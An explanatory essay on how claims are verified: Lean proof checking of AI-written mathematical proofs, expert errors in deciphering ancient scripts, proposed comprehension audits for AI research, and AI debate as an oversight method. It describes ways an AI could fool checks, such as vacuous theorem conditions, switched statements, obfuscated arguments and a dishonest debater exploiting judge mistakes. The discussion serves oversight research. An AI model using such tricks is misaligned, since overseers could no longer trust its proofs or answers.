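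Multiplying the factors together shows only that they produce the original number. It does not show that an AI system found them, how much a person helped, or that the encryption people use today is in danger. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, argues that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit numbers in common use.

### How a proof checker works

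Most mathematical claims have no such short check, so a proof checker runs a very long series of tiny ones instead. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even.

The author first defines *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*, then states that if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*. The author can write the definition and the statement without a proof, but a person has to read them and decide whether they mean what they should.

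Since *m* and *n* are even, *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), so *a* + *b* is the whole number that the definition requires. Lean stores this proof as a construction that takes *a* and *b* and returns *a* + *b*, together with the reasons the equation holds. It does not matter whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI model came up with the construction.

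A program called the kernel then checks that each piece of the construction fits the next under a fixed set of rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If the kernel has no faults, its result is just as reliable when the proof's author is incompetent or dishonest.

Last, someone asks Lean to list the axioms, the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* allows three:

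- two statements that imply each other count as equal
- one can choose an element from any collection that has one
- equivalent things become equal when someone groups them together

Any other axiom on the list is a warning. Lean lets authors write *sorry* in place of a missing step, and the *sorry* appears on the list as an extra axiom. Authors can also add their own axioms, including false ones. Jason Rute (2025) told other Lean users that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

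Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI systems now write millions of lines in days, so trust in these proofs depends more on the kernel.

Kernels do have faults. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, replied in effect that the false proof had passed both checkers only because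 of two unrelated faults, since fixed, and that nanoda caught every other kernel fault found in a later search. Both can be right, because the later faults came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anyone had put forward.

The developers also responded with a new checker, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote it under close supervision and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory contains none. The argument is somewhat circular because Lean's original kernel checked that proof, but this would matter only if the kernel had a fault that this particular proof happened to exploit. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to. Lean's official manual still puts unreviewed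 AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones.

### Seventeen million lines

All of this was applied to the Riemann hypothesis within weeks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note and no paper. At one minute a line, a person working full-time would need about 140 years to read the proof.

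The statement takes up a few lines. The zeta function assigns a value to every complex number *s* except 1, and its zeros, the points where that value is 0, govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, states the hypothesis roughly as follows:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½

The second condition excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is needed because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the library had to assign the zeta function a value at 1, where it is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

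Alpöge could not have adjusted this statement to suit the proof, because others had written it first. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project that produced it. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes, from the same body of definitions. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that impossible, so their proof also tests the definitions.

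On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland published most of the main checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Each check guards against a different error.

| Check | Error it could catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or unfinished steps | No errors |
| List the axioms | Gaps and added assumptions | Only the three standard ones |
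| Compare Mathlib's files with the official copies | Altered definitions | All 8,322 identical |
| Compare the theorems with a separate copy of the statements | A proof of something else | All five match |
| Run nanoda and con-leche | Faults in Lean's own kernel | Both accepted the proof |

Some checkers gave no verdict at first. An older version of con-leche stopped because it could not handle one construction in the proof. Another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five files, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Neither interruption counts against the proof, because neither checker had found an error when it stopped.

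By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, and a certification appeared on the Lean community blog. The final checks ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any hidden instructions. Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and also found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

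On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Its statements were identical to the original's, so nobody had to examine them again, and six kernels accepted it. At a minute a line, a person could read the shorter version in about 32 working weeks.

Understanding why the hypothesis is true takes far more reading than accepting that it is, and mathematicians have complained that such proofs explain too little. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

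### A machine proof, then shorter ones

When OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, people had arguments they could follow almost at once. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The task is to find out whether any set of answers meets every condition. Trying every set takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant *c* above zero such that no method can solve every puzzle in fewer than about 2^(*cn*) steps. Refuting it meant showing that, however small *c* is, some method can solve every puzzle in fewer steps than that.

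Anyone can check a set of answers by plugging them in, but even a million fast runs would not prove the claim about speed, because it covers the hardest puzzles of every size. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of that claim, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The simpler proofs were written after the answer was known, so they are not independent discoveries. This hardly matters, because a reader can check a proof line by line wherever it came from. The simpler proofs also guard against an error that no kernel could detect. To state the result in Lean, someone has to define a "step". If the definition let a computer multiply numbers of any length in a single step, fast methods for 3-SAT would be easy to find, but they would not show that real computers can solve it quickly. A researcher who reaches the same conclusion using the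 ordinary definition has ruled out that mistake.

### Proving the wrong theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because it uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis relies on the same convention, because without *n* = 0 it would not exclude the zero at −2.

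The Fermat mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, for instance by asking for a number both above 3 and below 2, nothing can meet them, so the theorem is trivially true and the kernel will accept a proof at once. Rute mentions this as a simple way for an AI system to make a proof look believable. A reader can guard against it by finding an example that meets all the conditions.

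More often, the formal statement is a valid theorem but a smaller one than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290 (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

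The same thing happened in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. Lean checked one counterexample, which is enough to disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accompanying papers also say that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the checked proof does not cover that claim.

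Small projects make the same mistake. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

The main tool for detecting a switched statement is a program called comparator. Someone other than the prover writes a challenge file that states the theorem without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof is of exactly that theorem, down to every definition it uses, and that it relies on no forbidden axioms. This catches a trick that the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about, in which an author redefines ordinary arithmetic so that a different statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But if the challenge file is wrong, comparator will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

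For some theorems, the challenge file is too long for anyone to check easily. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

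That is reasonable, but it covers only one kind of error. Mathematicians already believed the classification, so if one definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group that exists, and the statement would be false. But if a definition let in too many groups, every simple group would still be on the list and the proof would still pass. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about what AI can contribute but warns that a careless rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

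### Where no such check exists

Lean cannot certify a forecast. It could confirm that a river will flood if a given amount of rain falls on ground that can absorb only a certain amount, but not that the rain will fall. Even after the event, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the stated probability was right. If a system gave a flood a 70 percent chance and the river stayed low, the forecast may still have been good.

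Physical evidence can test parts of a historical interpretation. Ford and colleagues tested 54 pottery fragments from around El Pilar, on the border of Belize and Guatemala, and found cacao in homes of every size. This counts against the view, often held by writers on the Maya, that cacao was a luxury for the powerful, but it doesn't show what the drink meant to the people who drank it. The residue at Río Azul likewise shows that someone put cacao in the tomb, but no instrument can detect whether the mourners meant it to feed the dead man or to impress other people.

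Some narrow facts about AI systems can be proved as in mathematics, because a trained model is a precisely defined object. For example, researchers have proved for some small networks that slight changes to a picture cannot alter how the network labels it. But to prove that a system is safe, someone would first have to define harm in a formal language, for every answer the system might give and everything people might do with it. A Lean expert can spot a stray zero in a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a definition of harm would be far longer, and people would disagree about what it should say. An AI system could write the definition, as one did for the finite simple groups, but those definitions had to agree with a theorem that mathematicians already believed. No such theorem about safety exists, so a proof might pass only because the definition left something out.

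## How did experts decide, and how often were they wrong?

When a claim can't be checked by a proof or tested against physical evidence, experts have to judge it. They can accept a wrong reading or reject a right one, and trying hard to avoid one mistake usually leads to more of the other. Specialists may have been right to dismiss every reading of the Indus script proposed over the past century, but that doesn't show they would recognise the correct one.

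The famous cases don't show how often experts are wrong, because historians remember the great blunders and hardly anyone records the many bad solutions that specialists rightly ignored. The cases are more useful for finding out why experts went wrong and what changed their minds.

### Kircher's obelisks

Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit in Rome, was the leading authority on hieroglyphs in the seventeenth century. With support from popes and the Holy Roman Emperor, he published long translations of the inscriptions on the city's Egyptian obelisks. He read one cartouche, which contains only the name of the pharaoh Apries, as a sentence about winning the blessings of Osiris and the Nile through sacred ceremonies.

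Kircher was an expert in Coptic, the language of Egypt's Christians. He introduced many European scholars to it and argued correctly that it descended from ancient Egyptian, which later helped Champollion. People could easily assume that he was right about obelisks too. His readers also shared his belief, taken from ancient Greek writers, that hieroglyphs expressed hidden ideas, so they were not surprised when he translated a few signs as a whole sentence of theology.

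In 1715 the German scholar Johann Burkhard Mencke told a story about what amounts to a control test. Andreas Müller, an orientalist in Berlin, supposedly made up meaningless characters, sent them to Kircher as Egyptian writing and got back a translation. Mencke was writing a satire on charlatans, so the story may not be true. By then many scholars had stopped believing Kircher's translations, but the idea behind them, that hieroglyphs did not record sounds, lasted until the 1820s.

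### Thompson and the Maya syllables

With Maya writing, the experts made the opposite mistake. When Yuri Knorozov published his syllabic readings in 1952, the most influential specialist was Eric Thompson, a British archaeologist. Thompson believed that most Maya signs stood for whole words or ideas, and he attacked Knorozov in print from 1953 onwards. He had some good reasons, since several of Knorozov's readings were wrong and earlier phonetic decipherments had failed. But he also treated the work as propaganda, because the Soviet journal that published it had presented it as a triumph of Marxist method. Most Western specialists followed Thompson for about two decades.

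Thompson could change his mind. In 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff showed that the dates on monuments at Piedras Negras, in Guatemala, fell into groups that each fitted a human lifetime, so the inscriptions probably recorded the lives of rulers. Thompson had long held that they dealt with the calendar and the gods, but he soon agreed with her. Her argument rested on dates, which he understood as well as anyone, and it didn't require him to accept any reading of a glyph as a syllable.

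Meanwhile, other people were using Knorozov's values. In the 1960s David Kelley read a name at Chichén Itzá, in Mexico, as *ka-ku-pa-ka-la*. Spanish colonial records, which Knorozov's work could not have influenced, mention a leader called Kakupacal. In the 1970s linguists who knew Mayan languages joined the work and found familiar grammar in the texts, such as sentences that began with the verb. Thompson died in 1975, when opinion was only starting to turn in Knorozov's favor.

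### Beattie's objections to Linear B

Michael Ventris won over most specialists within about four years, but some well-qualified people never accepted his decipherment. One was Arthur Beattie, a leading British expert on Greek dialects who had taught Chadwick at Cambridge. Ventris and Chadwick showed Beattie their early work in 1952, hoping he would join them. Instead, he wrote a long attack without seeing their full account of the tablets, and published it a few weeks after that book came out in 1956.

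Beattie's best point was that Ventris might have fixed the sound values using the same words that read so well as Greek. Chadwick replied with a puzzle adapted from the classicist Leonard Palmer. Suppose a coded English text contains two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. A solver who guesses that the first noun is *god* also gets *dog*, *go*, *do*, *good* and *odd*. It doesn't matter which word the solver started with, because a wrong guess would have turned the others into nonsense.

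Chadwick then listed 11 Greek words from the tablets in which every sign value appears at least twice. This is a good answer to Beattie, but it is weaker than the puzzle makes it seem, because English spelling allows no variation in *god* and *dog*, while the Linear B rules allow a good deal, and because Chadwick chose his 11 words from a much longer list. A reader could have run a stricter test by trying every word whose meaning was clear from a drawing.

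Ernst Grumach, a professor in Berlin, asked whether the spelling rules merely made foreign words look Greek. Chadwick pointed to the words beside drawings of swords, cloths and vessels, which closely matched the Greek names for those things. He also cited a less obvious match with Greek. The sign *qe*, which means "and", also begins the word for "four", much as later Greek has *te* and *tessares*. But Sanskrit has a similar pair, *ca* and *catur*, so the match isn't unique to Greek.

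Palaima argues that many of the critics applied the wrong standard of proof. They had trained on alphabetic texts and thought that a script with so many possible readings could never be proved to record Greek. By the same standard, the Greek texts from Cyprus couldn't be proved to be Greek either. Palaima compares the critics' demonstrations to the old joke that *ghoti* could spell "fish", with *gh* as in *tough*, *o* as in *women* and *ti* as in *action*. English readers aren't fooled, because *gh* never has that sound at the start of a word. Linear B's spelling rules similarly limit how its signs can be read.

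Palaima was writing about 60 years later, when it was easy to see who had been right. He also accuses Chadwick's history of creating a "myth of inevitability". Ventris was trying to fit Etruscan-like values to the tablets until the final months. His work looked tidier afterwards than it was, which is a reason for caution in judging new claims by how methodical their authors seem.

### What persuaded the others

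Many specialists changed their minds after others had tested the key on material Ventris had not used. Ernst Sittig, a German scholar with a rival decipherment, abandoned it in May 1953 and wrote that the new tablet from Pylos had removed all doubt. The same find convinced Emmett Bennett, who had edited the earlier Pylos tablets. Johannes Friedrich, who had just written a book on decipherments, told Ventris in February 1954 that the solution looked right, but he waited nearly two years before endorsing it publicly.

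Specialists in the history of Greek had another reason to believe the decipherment. Unfamiliar forms on the tablets troubled scholars who knew only classical Greek, but historical linguists had predicted some of them, as they had the sound in *qe*. For instance, they had inferred that one kind of Greek participle once had a suffix in *-wos-*, which was later replaced in most of the participle's forms. The tablets have *a-ra-ru-wo-a*, "fitted", which preserves the older suffix after the loss of its *s*. Ventris had studied Greek only at school, so he was unlikely to have produced this match on purpose.

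Pierre Chantraine, a leading expert on Greek in Paris, spent 20 pages listing difficulties and still concluded that the decipherment was on the right lines. He could do both because he judged whether the system worked separately from the many doubtful words. Judging the decipherment took more than knowledge of Greek. Beattie knew Greek well, but Chadwick says Beattie never understood how Ventris had built the grid.

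### An unsettled case from Iran

One current dispute concerns Linear Elamite, a script about 4,000 years old from what is now southern Iran. In *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (2022), Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues announced that they had deciphered it. *Breaking the Code* (2022), their account for general readers, counts successful decipherments among the few definitive results in the humanities.

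*Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* (Hammer, 2025) describes how the French archaeologist François Desset made his breakthrough with Linear Elamite. In 1905 the linguist Ferdinand Bork had used a stone inscribed in both Linear Elamite and Akkadian to work out seven sounds from two names. In 2017, while studying photographs of silver vessels, Desset noticed a recurring group of four signs. It began with Bork's *shi*, and its last two signs were identical. The name of an Elamite king, Shilhaha, fitted the pattern as *shi-l-ha-ha*. Another group contained Bork's *r* and fitted Eparti, the name of a king who was probably Shilhaha's father. Within 15 minutes Desset had five new sounds, which led him to other names.

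The vessels carry 759 signs, about 40 percent of all those known, and belong to a family of art dealers who have no documents showing where the vessels were found. Many scholars assumed they were fakes. A metallurgist later found that the silver alloy matched other vessels of the period, which supports the age of the metal, but a forger could have engraved old silver. Desset argues that no forger could have written so many signs with coherent text among them. His argument is reasonable where the text makes sense using Bork's sound values, which were worked out without the vessels, but circular where it relies on values Desset derived from the vessels themselves.

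According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?*, the team said they could read 72 signs, more than 96 percent of those known, but did not yet call the decipherment complete. Desset told the magazine that he can sound out 1,810 of the 1,863 sign occurrences in the surviving texts, but can make sense of only a few words. In *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing and a Curious Way of Doing Journalism*, Gianni Marchesi, one of the team's five authors, blames this on poor knowledge of Elamite grammar and vocabulary. He was objecting to a report that their peers were hotly debating the claim, and replied that the paper had passed double-blind review and had so far received only positive reactions.

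Since then, specialists have openly disagreed. Jacob Dahl, a specialist in ancient Iran and Mesopotamia at Oxford, told Hammer that the team was "certainly not correct" to say the script has no signs for whole words. He called much of Desset's work "complete rubbish". In a paper, Dahl also objects that the team dated some objects too early without hard evidence and failed to cite earlier research. The Slop News, which relays other outlets' reporting, quotes two specialists in Near Eastern languages who find the team's case largely convincing. It also quotes the linguist Michael Mäder, who accepts only about 15 sound values as confirmed and thinks that about 70 percent of the signs are phonetic.

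The experts disagree about how many values are secure and whether every sign records a sound, and a vote would not settle either question. Other scholars could test the team's proposed values on inscriptions the team did not use to derive them. In 2026 the team published *Linear Elamite Texts from Susa*, the first of three planned volumes, which makes its transcriptions easier to check. Elamite also survives in readable cuneiform, as a commenter notes on Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026), so specialists can look for known Elamite grammar in the transcriptions. But this grammar test is weaker than it was for Greek, because Elamite has no known relatives and scholars still find it difficult.

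Some researchers are also examining the team's proposals for Proto-Elamite, an older script from the same region. Kelley compares the signs that the team thinks recorded sounds with Dahl's list of possible syllable signs. Seventy signs are on the team's list but not in Dahl's published sample, and 39 are in Dahl's sample but not on the team's list. With this much disagreement about which signs recorded sounds, any words read from them are very tentative.

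### A new solution every week

Desset's critics had one detailed paper to examine, while people who work on the Indus script have far more to read. A decipherment of that script could now win the $1 million prize that the chief minister of Tamil Nadu announced in January 2025. In Chennai, the state's capital, Hammer met two amateurs who both base their readings on early relatives of Tamil. Sukumar Rajagopal thinks about half the seals describe events in the sky, and says he has deciphered 70 of them with confidence. Sumangali Kidambi Venkatesan thinks most seals are shipping instructions, so the two cannot both be right about most seals.

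Rajesh Rao told National Geographic that people should not dismiss new methods out of hand, but that the field needs "rigor and peer review". Nobody has said who would have time to provide it. Rao receives proposed solutions every week and could easily spend a day checking each one. At one a week, that would take about ten working weeks a year.

Quick checks can reduce the work of judging proposed readings. Mahadevan (2002), in *Aryan or Dravidian or Neither?*, examined five books that claimed to explain the Indus signs and recommended three tests. A reading should go in the right direction, which scholars have established is generally from right to left. Its words should begin and end where the statistics suggest. The sound assigned to each sign should occur in the same positions as the sign. For example, the most common sign, which looks like a jar, never comes first in an inscription.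 In a script of simple syllables, it probably isn't a vowel, because a vowel would often come first.

Two of the books, one Sanskrit and the other Tamil, failed at once because they read the signs from left to right. The Tamil one also gave the same ending, *-(a)n*, to more than 40 signs, which made it easy to find men's names. Iravatham Mahadevan himself thought the language was probably an early relative of Tamil, so his harshness towards the Tamil books suggests he judged them fairly. He warned that these tests can only eliminate readings. A wrong reading can pass all three, and a correct one could fail if scholars have misjudged where the words divide.

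### Di Mino's Linear A

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist in New York State, announced that he had deciphered Linear A. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), whose writer knows him socially, reported that he had proposed readings for 40 signs, 13 of which had no previously accepted sound, and translated 408 words. The main idea was his own, and he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write programs that searched the texts and let him test his ideas quickly.

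Di Mino's argument began with a prayer formula found at several hilltop sanctuaries in Crete. Its first word includes a sign with no accepted sound, called \*301. Di Mino read the sign as *na*, connected the word with a Semitic root meaning "to dwell", and concluded that the language was an extinct relative of Hebrew. But another sign already has the value *na*, and it occurs four times in the version of the inscription printed in AI Clambake. This doesn't refute him, because scripts can have two signs for similar sounds, but he needs to explain why the scribe would use a different sign in that one word.

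AI Clambake said that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. In September, Stuff, a South African technology site, republished an article that included no verdict from them, and neither university appears to have published one since. The reviewers may be unconvinced, busy or still undecided.

The reviewers may never be able to confirm Di Mino's reading. Stuff reports that only about 7,500 characters of text survive, which Elizabeth Barber calculated is too few if the language works like Hebrew or Arabic. The reviewers could more quickly test his separate claim to have found the sounds of five unread signs in Linear B. Since Linear B records Greek, specialists can put in the five values and see whether Greek words appear. Many of the unread signs are rare, so there may be few words to try, but the result would not depend on anyone's opinion of Minoan prayers.

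### Who judges what AI produces?

Mathematicians increasingly leave it to programs such as Lean to check whether a proof is valid, but they still have to judge what the proof is worth. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving these problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

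The proxy used to work well because a person who solved a famous problem could usually explain the new ideas to others. Someone who produces a proof millions of lines long may not be able to do that. One objection to the medallists' view is that people who only need the theorem can use it safely without understanding the proof, and mathematicians can study the proof later. The harm the companies do therefore depends largely on whether people keep studying proofs when the prizes and headlines go to solutions. The medallists are leading experts in the subject, but they also have a stake in what it rewards.

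Experts also need time to read everything. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and its moderators were seeing more thin papers. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. A limit per person can't stop growth in the number of people submitting, and it doesn't help readers tell which papers are right, since moderators don't review them as a journal would.

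### Oral exams for AI researchers

People responsible for research at AI companies may no longer read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper, published in October 2026, proposes that independent auditors examine researchers on their own work, much as a university examines a doctoral student.

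The auditors choose an important experiment or system change and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, in which the researchers have to explain how the work is designed, what the code does, why they made each major choice and what the results mean. The researchers can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

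The auditors grade the team on what it understood when it approved the work, so cramming before the audit should not count. A team that fails must pause any release that depends on the work until it fixes the problem. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases.

The company would audit only a sample of its research. If a share *p* of all projects would fail, and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

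1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors missed half of them, 17 audits at a 25 percent failure rate would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, rather than 99 percent.

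The paper uses code from 224 organisations that publish AI software as evidence that human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. These figures are consistent with declining attention but are only indirect evidence of it. Reviewers might comment less because the code is better or because they discuss it elsewhere, and AI companies' private research may look different.

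No company has tried the audits, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors would also need long-term access to a company's secrets. Companies now grant that access voluntarily, so an auditor who depends on it might hesitate to fail anyone. Researchers could appeal against a failure but would have no reason to appeal against a pass they did not deserve, so appeals would correct only mistaken failures. The review board could look for mistaken passes by having a second team of auditors examine some of the projects that passed.

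An audit also tests whether people can explain their work, which doesn't show that the work is right. Beattie might have failed an audit on how Ventris built his grid, and finding that out early could have improved the debate. But Kircher could have explained his reading of every sign on an obelisk at length, even though his readings were wrong.

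## Do debate and other oversight methods supply these tests?

Kircher explained his obelisks to readers who could not contradict him. Researchers who work on supervising AI systems have tried to help people judge an AI's answers, usually by having a second AI system attack the answer or make it easier to check. Each method includes some of the tests that decipherers came to rely on and omits others.

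### How a debate works

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. The systems take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Since one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

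In the first experiment, the judge, a small program, had to identify a handwritten digit. The debaters could see the whole picture, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The set-up favoured the honest side because debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, whereas a debater who uses words can lie.

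A chess game illustrates the theoretical promise of debate. Suppose an AI system claims that White can force a win from a certain position. To confirm this alone, a person would have to consider every reply Black might make, then every reply to White's next move, and so on. But if an equally strong system plays Black and loses, the person only needs to know the rules to see who won. Irving and colleagues argued that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle a far larger class of questions this way than by checking a single argument.

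Outside games, the debaters have to narrow the question down themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing what it does. The second disputes a step that relies on a software library, saying that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

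Part of the argument over Linear B narrowed in the same way, to whether the excavators had found the tripod tablet before or after the date of Ventris's note. Anyone could compare those dates without knowing Greek.

A debate that goes well therefore combines two of the decipherers' tests. An opponent searches the answer for inconsistencies, and the judge settles the last disagreement by looking at something outside the argument. But neither side has to predict anything, and held-out evidence is used only if a debater brings it up. Debate also doesn't supply independent corroboration, because the debaters are usually copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, and neither will challenge a false claim that both accept.

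### What the proofs take for granted

The original theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocol, one system writes out its argument step by step, and the other can stop it to dispute any step. A person judges only the disputed step, and whichever system was right about it wins. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can point to it. The honest side needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

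The number of human judgments also stays the same however long the problem is. To train a model to write contracts, people would judge a small, fixed number of sentences per contract instead of reading each one in full.

A fixed number of judgments can still be large. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol requires repeated judgments of the disputed step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the formula for how many, 192*d*² log 100. If the final answer is only as sensitive as the individual judgments are, *d* is 150 and the formula gives about 20 million judgments. The constants come from a proof, and practical versions could probably use far fewer judgments, but the theorem doesn't establish how many fewer.

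The proofs also assume that the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could in principle check from beginning to end. A system that recognises a promising drug from patterns in millions of experiments may have no such reasoning to write out. Even when an argument breaks into steps, people may judge them badly. In 2020 William Saunders and colleagues gave each judge a single step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

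The judge's small errors matter because the opponent chooses which step the judge checks. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the judge would get each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The judge's chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. An opponent who could predict the judge's mistakes could therefore defeat a correct argument about 63 percent of the time, even though the judge checks only one step.

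Finally, one debater has to argue for the truth and be about as capable as the other. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which it may not be. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even when both debaters know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in experiments with people in 2020. Newbold's reading of the Voynich manuscript was similarly protected for ten years because few people could examine the tiny strokes it was based on.

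The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes the rules of debate so that an argument nobody can check will lose. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each part. The prover must then identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it can't, the estimator wins. Some correct arguments also lose, because their conclusions depend on very exact probabilities for many parts. Three other researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, and became co-authors.

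### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers test whether the opponent in a debate helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Consultancy is similar to asking a chatbot for advice. In many experiments, researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time. This serves as a control test because it shows how often the judge accepts an argument that should fail. Outside experiments, nobody assigns the answers, so consultancy provides only the judge's own opinion of a one-sided case.

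In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time and model judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent with neither the story nor a debate.

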